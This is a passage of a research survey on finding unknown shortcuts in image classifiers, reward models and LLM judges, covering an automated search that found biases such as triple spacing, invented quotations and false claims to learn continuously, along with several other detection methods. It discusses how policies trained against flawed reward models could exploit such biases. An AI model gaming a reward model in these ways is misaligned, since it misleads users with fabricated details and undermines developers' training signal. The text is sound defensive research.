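People can recognise shortcuts in a model's explanations that they could not have named in advance, as they did with the horse tag, the aeroplane borders and the agar behind the sugar-beet leaves. In all three cases, though, the pictures they inspected contained the cue. This partly explains why Lapuschkin and colleagues succeeded while Adebayo and colleagues report failures. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined heatmaps for a whole set of horse pictures, a fifth of which had the tag, whereas Adebayo and colleagues tested for unknown cues using only pictures without the cue.

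People who check only a small sample can easily miss a rare cue. If 20% of the pictures have a tag, someone who looks at ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged picture. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 10%. Grouping the heatmaps for all the pictures avoids relying on a random sample, but it can't find a cue that is missing from the data, such as a marking used only at another hospital.

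The viewers' expertise matters too. The sugar-beet case needed a plant physiologist, and the researchers who found the aeroplane borders knew how they had prepared the pictures. The participants in the two user studies, from 2020 and 2022, were mostly not experts in the task, and they saw explanations from older methods.

Newer methods help the viewer more by describing a suspected cue in words. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use AI models to describe the sounds behind a classifier's decisions and identify what recurs. They found that one classifier used laughter to detect applause.

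## An automated search for biases in one reward model

Researchers can also use language models to suggest what a reward model might favour, then test each suggestion on edited answers. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search of this kind that starts without a list of suspected shortcuts.

Fein and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Its developers had already checked it for style bias. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports its results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer when the answers differ in style. It scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5% on the three levels of difficulty, while Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 81.0%, 71.4% and 56.1%. The model did well on the differences in style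 that people had thought to test.

### What counts as a bias

The search uses counterfactual pairs and takes two measurements for each attribute A:

reward difference = average of [r(answer with A) − r(same answer without A)]

judge win rate = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the version with A

The LLM judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attribute is a bias if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with it (a reward difference above zero) but the judge prefers answers without it (a judge win rate below 50%).

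This definition does not use annotators' judgments. Wang and colleagues note that, for any two models, the same procedure would find attributes that one favors and the other disfavors, even if neither model is better, so calling the result a bias depends on trusting the judge.

They also measured the effect of formatting, which earlier studies had examined in other reward models. The Skywork model generally favoured bold type, but it favoured lists only in answers to how-to questions, where numbered steps are often useful.

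### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging, workplace emails and the meaning of dreams, and had a language model generate user prompts for each. The search then treats each topic separately:

1. Six language models, most of them small, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests attributes that set them apart. It sees the scores upside down, so the answers that the reward model liked best appear to be the worst. This encourages the language model to look for faults in them. The search starts with 64 attributes.
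3. Language models rewrite sampled answers to add each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
4. The search discards some of the attributes with the smallest reward differences or the highest judge win rates. It keeps 16, giving priority to those that no other attribute beats on both measures.
5. A language model writes four variations of each remaining attribute, with the earlier results in view, and the search tests them in the same way. After five rounds of testing, it keeps up to 10 attributes.

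This comes to 320 attributes per topic, or 6,400 across all topics. With so many candidates, some would look like biases by chance, so Wang and colleagues retested the remaining ones on prompts the search had not used. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each produced a separate set of rewrites.

Each set gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large if the attribute made no difference. Wang and colleagues took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17 for the number of attributes in the final test, and required the result to be below 0.01. The middle value therefore had to be below about 0.0003. This required a clear effect with at least two of the three rewriters, so one bad rewriter couldn't produce a finding alone.

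### The ten biases

The 17 attributes in the final test came from seven of the 20 topics. Ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge. In the table, the reward differences and win rates are averages over the three rewriters, and the last column gives the share of sampled answers that already had the attribute.

| Attribute | Topic | Reward difference | Judge win rate | Already present |
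|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | +2.82 | 21% | 6.0% |
| Explains technical terms in brackets | AI consciousness | +1.72 | 34% | 5.5% |
| Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | +1.47 | 20% | 0.0% |
| Opens by claiming to be objective "as an AI" | Politics | +1.27 | 39% | 0.4% |
| Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | Made-up events | +1.21 | 13% | 1.6% |
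| Encourages the user to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.21 | 33% | 16.5% |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | +1.19 | 34% | 5.5% |
| Puts triple spaces between words | Politics | +1.16 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Claims to learn continuously | AI consciousness | +0.79 | 12% | 10.2% |
| Calls vigilance responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.56 | 22% | 33.1% |

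For seven of these biases, the reward clearly increased with every rewriter. Grok's rewrites showed no clear increase in reward for the reporting checklist, the advice to gather evidence, or the mistakes that get people caught.

One attribute that failed the test was ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" The phrase raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters, but it didn't count as a bias because the judge favored neither version, with a win rate of 50%. It is still a shortcut in the ordinary sense, since it raises the reward without improving the answer. A judge that reads one pair at a time might also have favored neither version if the only difference were a single mention of a goblin.

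### Triple spaces

None of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces between words, so the search could not have copied this attribute from them. It started from a typo in a sampled answer and reached triple spacing in four steps, through successive rounds of variation and testing.

For questions about politics, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.16 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a 76% chance that people prefer the spaced version, but the judge preferred it in 2% of pairs.

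Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. It raised the average reward on 13 of them (two of the increases were too small to distinguish from zero) and lowered it on seven. The largest increase was 2.37 points, on conspiracy theories, and the largest decrease was 3.68 points, on workplace emails. The average change over all 20 topics was only 0.07 points. Even a developer who thought to test for odd spacing would probably have concluded that it had no effect if they used a mixture of prompts and looked only at the average.

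It isn't clear why the effect changes direction. One guess is that the spacing makes answers harder for the reward model to process, which would raise low scores, such as those for refusals to give an opinion, and lower high ones. Comparing the effect on high-scoring and low-scoring answers within one topic would test this.

Earlier work had already tested odd spacing. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), the robustness test later used on Crome, included typos and extra spaces around punctuation, and tested an earlier Skywork model. But it made the same kind of change to both answers, treating spacing as something that might confuse a reward model rather than something the model might favor. The preference for triple spaces was therefore unanticipated under the dating test, although anyone who had read the paper would have had a reason to look at spacing.

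The judge had no instruction about spacing but still rejected the spaced version almost every time, and a person presumably would too. However, annotators explaining their choices between ordinary answers would have had no reason to mention spacing. A general criterion such as "the text should be easy to read" would have covered it, provided that training applied the criterion to answers with this fault.

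### Invented details

The quotation attribute came from questions about plausible events that never happened. In one example, a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll, and the assistant originally answered that it could not provide that information. The rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. Another attribute from the same topic also reached the final test. It consisted of pretending to have just run a search and reporting the findings. This attribute raised the reward by 2.68 points with one rewriter but by 0.19 with another, and it missed the threshold.

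Wang and colleagues warn that the search may find only a special case of a more general bias, so a person should still read the results. They then tested a broader attribute, invented detail in general, which they wrote themselves before seeing the test results. They told the rewriters not to change whether the answer refused the request, since switching from refusing to complying could affect the score by itself. Invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, and the judge preferred the version with them in 15.6% of pairs.

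This fault is more serious than triple spacing but less surprising. As the paper notes, earlier work had already found that reward models favour hallucination, or made-up content. The search added a specific form of the problem and a measurement of it in a leading model.

### Whether the pairs isolate one attribute

Each measurement depends on the rewriters changing only the attribute in question. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is asked to change. In an invented example where correcting typos adds 0.5 points to the score and the attribute adds nothing, comparing the original with the rewrite would make the attribute appear to add 0.5. *RATE* avoids this by comparing two rewrites with each other, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

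Wang and colleagues usually compared a rewrite with the original answer, which saves money but allows this error. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and their checks suggest that this mostly worked. GPT-5 mini graded how minimal the changes were and gave 95% to 99% of each model's rewrites a 9 or 10 out of 10, though it was grading some of its own rewrites. Using three rewriters also reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of habits all three share.

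When the original answer is a short refusal, adding almost any relevant sentence may raise the reward model's score. For example, one original answer to a question about contrails was "I can't help with that." The rewrite kept that sentence and suggested a mental health professional, which took the answer from 5 words to 18. Several of the ten attributes add material to refusals in this way. Adding an unrelated but harmless sentence to the same answers would be a useful control.

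*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, tests each suggested behaviour in two ways. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. When GPT-4o suggested the behaviours, between 46% and 50% of its suggestions passed the first test, depending on the reward model, but only 35% to 38% passed both. These rates show how often a plausible explanation of a reward model's choice turns out to be wrong, but they don't apply directly to effects averaged over many prompts, because He and colleagues tested each suggestion on a single pair of answers.

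### How much people decided in advance

Although nobody gave the search a list of biases, people's expectations influenced which topics it covered. Some of the handwritten topics seem designed around familiar failures. One involves questions about made-up events, which can lead to hallucination, and two involve users who want agreement with a conspiracy theory or a misconception, which can encourage sycophancy.

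All ten biases came from five topics: made-up events, AI consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories and unethical requests. On each of these topics, a chatbot often has to refuse a request, hedge or correct the user. Someone who searched only practical topics, such as emails, webpages and school mathematics, might have found no biases and concluded that the reward model was sound.

The search also depends on what the sampled answers contain. Eight of the ten attributes already appeared in some of them. The other two, the triple spaces and the reporting checklist, did not, so the search can find attributes outside its samples. But it can only reach them through variations that each score well enough to be kept.

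The judge then decides which preferences are faults, and some of its decisions are debatable. Explaining technical terms in brackets could help a reader who doesn't know them, and suggesting professional help could be kind or condescending depending on the user. Wang and colleagues give examples and expect readers to agree that the rewrites are worse. Few would disagree about triple spaces and invented quotations, but another judge or a panel of annotators might count fewer of the milder attributes as faults.

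### What the search could have missed

To estimate how many biases the search overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three cues that software can detect reliably: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. The same model served as both the reward model and the judge. It added b points to the score of any answer with the cue when acting as the reward model, and subtracted b points when acting as the judge. Random noise added to both scores represented everything else that affects them.

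The language model that suggests attributes often named the planted cue even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the cue, and worse when nearly all or hardly any did. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias.

The test covered only the first step of the search, with 10 trials per condition. Nine successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. The planted cues were also well-known habits of chatbots. The language model succeeded even when the signals were very weak, which suggests, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that it wasn't relying only on what separated high scores from low ones. It may have suggested these cues partly because they are commonly suspected. If so, the test gives little evidence about whether it would suggest cues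 as strange as triple spacing.

A comparison of search designs raises a similar doubt about whether a repeat of the search would find the triple-spacing bias again. Wang and colleagues tested 320 attributes per topic in three ways: over five rounds, over three rounds with more variations in each, and all at once. The five-round search found the strongest and most varied biases, and the single round did worst. But they ran each design only once because of the cost, and they say firm conclusions would require more runs. Only six topics yielded attributes that passed the filters in this comparison, and politics, the source of the triple-spacing bias, was not one of them.

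The search's definition of bias can miss a known fault. Fein and colleagues tested this reward model on questions it could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time. Agreeing with the user's mistake may still lower the score on average, and this sycophancy would then not count as a bias in the search. The average also doesn't show which users or questions are affected.

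### Whether training would exploit these biases

Wang and colleagues caution that a language model trained against this reward might never learn some of the biases, because it would hardly ever produce the answers that earn the extra points. In the goblin example, training multiplied the odds of a rewarded feature by about 20. If one answer in a billion has triple spaces, the same increase would raise the rate to about 20 in a billion, too few for anyone to notice. A claim to learn continuously appeared in 10.2% of the sampled answers, and multiplying those odds by 20 would raise the rate to about 70%.

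The numbers are only illustrative, because the sampled answers came from six other models and the real bonuses differ. But the most surprising finding is probably among the least dangerous for ordinary training. Habits that a language model already has, such as making false claims about itself, are much more likely to spread.

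## How methods for finding unknown shortcuts compare

When heatmaps were grouped, a person had to judge each group. The automated search on the Skywork reward model relied on handwritten topics and an LLM judge. Other methods search other material, such as patterns in the text, numerical summaries of answers, or the scores of single words. All of these methods need some human input, even if it is only a rule about what should count.

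The methods also succeed in different ways. Recovering a shortcut that researchers already knew about shows that a method works, but not that it can find one nobody suspected. When a method finds a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data, researchers still need to test whether the trained model uses it.

### Patterns that a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) first gives a language model training examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that recur in the texts but aren't logically necessary for the task. Each pattern comes with a line of code that checks whether a text has it, for instance whether the second sentence contains a negation. The code runs on a sample of 5,000 examples, and a statistical test checks whether the pattern is associated with a particular label.

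An odds ratio measures the strength of the link by comparing the odds of a label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent. In MNLI, a dataset where each pair of sentences is labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are contradictions. A pattern has to pass the test on two separate parts of the sample, so few patterns survive by chance.

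Ten patterns remained on MNLI, including shared words as a sign of entailment, negation as a sign of contradiction and the length of the second sentence as a sign of neutral. The language model was not given a list of shortcuts to look for, but papers have described these three since 2018, and some of those papers may have been in its training data. Finding them is therefore weaker evidence that the method can detect unknown shortcuts than finding shortcuts in a dataset nobody had studied.

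Code can express more than a count of single words. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, and classifiers trained on it tend to treat the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. The ten words most strongly tied to the labels were all insults, but the patterns from the language model covered six of the eight groups annotated by the dataset's creators, missing only "male" and "female".

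Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers in six parts. In the Focus part, the patterns that marked rejected answers mostly involved length and formatting. Markdown headings mattered in the factuality part, as did a didactic opening sentence in the maths part. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. Nobody had told the system to look for any of these cues, though length, formatting and refusals were already familiar.

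The paper found these patterns in the data and calls them reward-model biases, but it did not test a reward model on them. A reward model could gain or lose points on the benchmark because of style, much as boxed answers could earn points on the maths questions in the first RewardBench. Some of these patterns may not be faults, since a refusal can be the right answer to a dangerous request.

In the sixth part, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether this part has no surface cues or has cues that their code can't express. Having too few examples would also produce this result. The method can't express topic, tone or anything else that depends on meaning, so finding no patterns is poor evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts.

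### Dimensions that a network learns and someone names

Sparse autoencoders can reach some of the differences that code misses, because they work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Movva and colleagues applied them to human preference data in 2025. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, extended the approach to LLM judges. They took 27,734 pairs of answers from three sets of human preferences, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the answers. The analysis then has four steps:

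1. An embedding model turns both answers into lists of numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active for any one pair.
3. GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs on which a feature is most active and describes what separates the two answers.
4. GPT-5 mini reads the description and says which answer in each of 100 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these choices match the feature's activity.

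Eighteen of the 32 features passed. A regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning when length and the other features stay the same.

Some results confirmed earlier work, such as the finding that answers that complied with an inappropriate request lost about six percentage points more with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. Other results were new, according to Wedgwood and colleagues. All three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty. Nobody had listed that preference as a possible shortcut, and it would be hard to express in code.

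A separate analysis of legal advice from Reddit found that GPT-5.1 favored answers about facts and formal processes more than Reddit users did, and favored answers that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment less. The difference was about 16 points. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the users' votes on only about 30% of pairs in the Reddit data, while chance agreement would be 50%. Either the votes mostly measured something other than the quality of the advice, or something was wrong with the labels, so this comparison provides little evidence about which side is biased.

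The readable features also leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how well the features predict each judge's choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 32 readable features scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Features that a network learned specifically to predict the choices scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of those had a description that passed the check. Nobody can yet describe what accounts for the difference, which could include shortcuts.

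These results are correlations, because the researchers did not edit any answers to see whether the judges' verdicts changed. A sparse autoencoder can also be applied to a reward model's own activations, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which brings it closer to what the model uses. There are too many features for people to review, so GPT-4o reads the texts that activate each feature and describes the feature. For example, one feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and respect.

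The paper then labels each feature positive or negative, depending on whether it rises or falls with human preferences. This can identify a feature that people dislike, but it would label as positive a feature that annotators share a weakness for, such as confidence in an answer.

*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar search for images. A network learns to compress each picture into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. Training encourages each number to capture a separate property, such as brightness or orientation. The method ranks the numbers by how much their values differ between classes. It then changes one number while holding the others fixed, and a person looks at how the rebuilt picture changes.

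Müller and colleagues found a shortcut in pictures of lemons labelled good or bad. One of the numbers that best predicted the label corresponded to the lemon's size in the picture. Bad lemons tended to appear in close-ups and good ones in distant shots. The researchers believe nobody had reported this shortcut before. In five other datasets, they recovered biases that were already known, including the background in bird photographs and the patient's position in chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19.

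In all six datasets, the shortcut was among the three most predictive numbers, so a person had few to check. This is encouraging, but in most of the datasets the researchers already knew what they hoped to find. They also did not check whether an ordinary classifier used the cues; they tested only the datasets.

This method complements heatmaps. Zoom affects a whole picture, so a heatmap can't isolate it, but a single number can represent it well. In a set of celebrity portraits, heatmaps highlighted hair, forehead and eyes, which looked reasonable, while one of the 32 numbers revealed the link between hair colour and gender. Heatmaps would probably be better at finding a small metal token. The token hardly affects how closely the rebuilt picture matches the original, so the network may not use any of its few numbers to represent it.

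The numbers don't always match human concepts either. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that no method can separate the underlying properties of a dataset without making assumptions about them. Shortcuts make the separation harder because they vary with the real evidence. In the X-rays, changing the number for the patient's position also changed how the lungs looked.

### From a pattern in the data to a model that uses it

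Editing examples can show which patterns affect a model's predictions. For each pattern that passed the statistical tests, Ravuru and Srivastava first check whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the model's probability for the associated label drops clearly, they conclude that the model exploits the pattern.

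BERT, a small language model often used for classification, exploited nine of the ten patterns on MNLI, and RoBERTa, a later model, exploited six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". Its odds ratio was 10, far above that of "never" alone, so anyone relying only on the statistics would have ranked it as a serious shortcut.

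Retraining BERT with the best method that used the patterns raised its accuracy on HANS from 52% to 65%. When several patterns occur in one text, the editor in the editing test usually removes them together, so the test gives only an upper limit on the effect of each one.

He and colleagues used the results of RewardExplainer's two tests, which add a behaviour and remove it, to train smaller language models to produce explanations that pass. For one reward model, explanations from the best of these smaller models passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's. Any change in the expected direction counts as a pass, however small, so random changes in the score would pass both tests about a quarter of the time if the two results were independent.

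To look for biases, they sampled 50 pairs of answers and kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered what was left. For one reward model this produced six faults:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning side topics that the user hadn't asked about
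- more forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Padding, polish and forcefulness are long-suspected shortcuts. The other three are more specific than anything on the usual lists, and an annotator could easily mistake "80–90% confidence" in an answer for a sign of care. However, the search was less open-ended than it seems, because the prompt that taught the explainer what to look for listed length, formatting, prestige language and confidence, and about a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from datasets built around known faults.

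He and colleagues then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer displayed one of the six faults. Accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the faults. On a second test, which measured bias, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data, so more of the gain depended on finding the faults.

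Scoring single tokens requires neither suggestions nor edits. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question about the greatest thing ever and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma. The search is narrow, but it covers every single-token answer to the question. It also measures the reward directly, so no further test is needed to show that the model responds to the token.

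The models ranked words for some minority groups near the very bottom, among slurs, violent crimes and fragments of broken code. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. Among more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

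Annotators presumably did not intend this. The researchers suspect that group names appeared mostly in rejected or unsafe training examples, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the names themselves. Others had already documented the same mistake in software that detects hate speech. By the dating test, outsiders had identified the cue in a related kind of model, but these reward models still relied on it.

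The scan also found that more common words tended to score higher, a cue that no annotator could have cited. After adjustment for whether a word is positive or negative, the link remained clear in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest, and in two when it asked for the best. The researchers think this tendency comes from the pretrained model, which learned to predict common words.

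The scan covers only single words, which have no layout, length or argument, so it can't reveal most of the failures that matter in practice. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping words to raise the score. The highest-scoring answers were mostly ungrammatical strings, often with emoji, and it is hard to infer a general preference from them.

### Whether a person has to decide what counts as a shortcut

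Müller and colleagues argue that human judgement is unavoidable. A model learns relations between inputs and labels from statistics alone, but deciding whether a relation is legitimate can require knowledge that the dataset doesn't contain. In their method, a person therefore makes the final decision about whether a relation is legitimate.

The statistical part of this argument is sound. Suppose that a bird's shape and the background each match the label in 95% of pictures, and that their mismatches are independent. Swapping the names of the two features would leave the statistics unchanged, so no test on those statistics could show which feature is the shortcut, however many pictures there were.

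UNMASK, for example, formally defines an attribute as spurious if its presence makes the label more or less likely. By that definition, the word "terrible" is a spurious cue in a negative film review. The statistical stage selected ten strongly predictive patterns from each of two sets of film reviews, probably words of this kind. The editing test then rejected all 13 patterns that were common enough to test.

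This result may seem odd, since a sentiment classifier surely responds to words like "terrible". The reason is probably that the edits have to preserve the meaning. If "terrible" becomes "awful", the review is still negative and the classifier still gets it right. The language models in this test thus applied a rule that people had supplied about which cues are legitimate. Under that rule, a cue is improper if removing it changes the classifier's answer but not the text's meaning.

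The rule doesn't always sort cues as a person would. On CivilComments, it classified all ten patterns as exploited, including derogatory language, which most people would call good evidence that a comment is toxic. A person who read the list would probably have removed that pattern.

So the judgement has to come from outside the data, but a person need not inspect every candidate. Müller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that machine-learning models have hardly any knowledge of the world beyond their dataset. This is truer of image classifiers than of the language models that now do the filtering. GPT-5.5 can recognise padding as a fault without being told why, because its training data includes a great deal of human opinion on the subject.

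What counts as a fault then depends on the filter's own preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 favours concrete and measurable advice more than people do, so it would be a poor judge of whether a reward model overrates such advice. Human preference labels have a similar weakness. RewardExplainer searches for biases only where the reward model disagrees with the human choice, so it would miss a fault that annotators consistently reward.

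Asking people to judge a named pattern is different from asking which answer they prefer. Someone who likes the jargon in a particular answer may still say that jargon shouldn't earn extra points. This difference is the best reason to keep people involved, and judging the patterns takes them little time once a method has reduced them to a short list.

### Training without naming the cue

Some methods try to weaken shortcuts without first identifying them. If these methods worked generally, people would not need to judge which features are shortcuts.

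*Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ordinary model, picks out the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those examples. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 pictures and the first model relies on the background. It would get the other 50 wrong. Counting each of those 50 pictures 19 times would balance the two kinds of picture, and the background would no longer predict the label.

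Giving the first model's mistakes extra weight in a second round of training requires no human judge, but it assumes that most of those mistakes are cases where a shortcut failed. Wrongly labelled pictures also count as mistakes and gain the same weight. If the background matched the bird in every picture, there would be no exceptions to learn from. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT got only about 3% of examples wrong, too few for the second round to work. When they trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on a related dataset, the method lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 75.4%.

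Developers also have to choose how much extra weight to give the mistakes. Accuracy on held-out data that share the shortcut is a poor guide to this choice, as it is to the strength of the gradient penalty. To choose well, they need validation examples labelled by whether the shortcut holds, though perhaps only a small set, and they can't label them without knowing what the shortcut is.

RRM, the reward-model method that pairs questions with answers to other questions, assumes instead that a feature is illegitimate if it earns reward regardless of the question. This assumption covers length, emoji and features that nobody has thought of. But it can miss shortcuts that depend on how the answer relates to the question. For example, it can miss agreement with the user's opinion, because an answer moved to a different question no longer agrees with anything the user said.

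Naming the cues in advance can work better. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed list of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The method learns how each one appears inside a reward model and adjusts the model's final layer to depend on it less. For each new dataset, the software selects which corrections to apply without data on which answers people preferred.

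They compared the corrections for named attributes with further RRM-based training in five reward models. On a set of human votes where style conflicts with the preferred answer, the original models averaged 33% accuracy. RRM-based training raised this to 38%, and the corrections raised it to 51%. On two other tests of bias, the corrections gained 4.1 and 2.3 percentage points more than RRM-based training.

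The advantage evidently depends on how a method uses the list of names, as well as on having the list. Liu and colleagues also trained the reward models on edited answers that displayed the named attributes, and this did worse on average than the RRM-based training. The tests also focus on familiar faults, which favours a method that starts from a list of them. Only the RRM-based training would have been expected to help with a fault missing from the list.

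### What each method leaves to people

The table includes grouped heatmaps and the search on the Skywork model for comparison. "New finds" means shortcuts that apparently nobody had previously reported for that kind of model or dataset.

| Method | What it searches over | What people supply | New finds | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns as code, Ravuru and Srivastava | Surface patterns suggested by a language model | Labels, and a rule that edits must keep the meaning | Few, if any; mostly known cues | Topic, tone and meaning |
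| Sparse autoencoders on answer pairs, Wedgwood and colleagues | Differences between embeddings | Preference data, and a view on whether people or judges are right | LLM judges' taste for concrete, measurable advice | Features without a readable description; whether the judge really uses a feature |
| RewardExplainer, He and colleagues | Differences between two answers | Human choices, and examples of known faults | Possibly side topics and repeated user details | Faults that annotators also reward |
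| Single-word scoring, Christian and colleagues | Every token in the vocabulary | A question, and human rankings to compare with | Low scores for minority groups; higher scores for common words | Length, layout, argument and most of what makes up a full answer |
| Image dimensions, Müller and colleagues | 10 or 32 learned properties of a picture | A person to interpret the top few | Zoom level in lemon pictures | Small details; cues tangled up with real evidence; whether a classifier uses them |
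| Grouped heatmaps | The parts of each picture that a model relied on | A person to judge each group | Padded borders in aeroplane pictures | Cues spread over the whole picture |
| Search on the Skywork model | Attributes that language models suggest and vary | Topics, and a trusted judge | Triple spaces between words | Other topics; faults the judge shares |
| Training without naming the cue | Nothing; it produces no list | An assumption about mistakes or off-topic answers, and sometimes sorted validation data | None that anyone could read | Cues that break the assumption |
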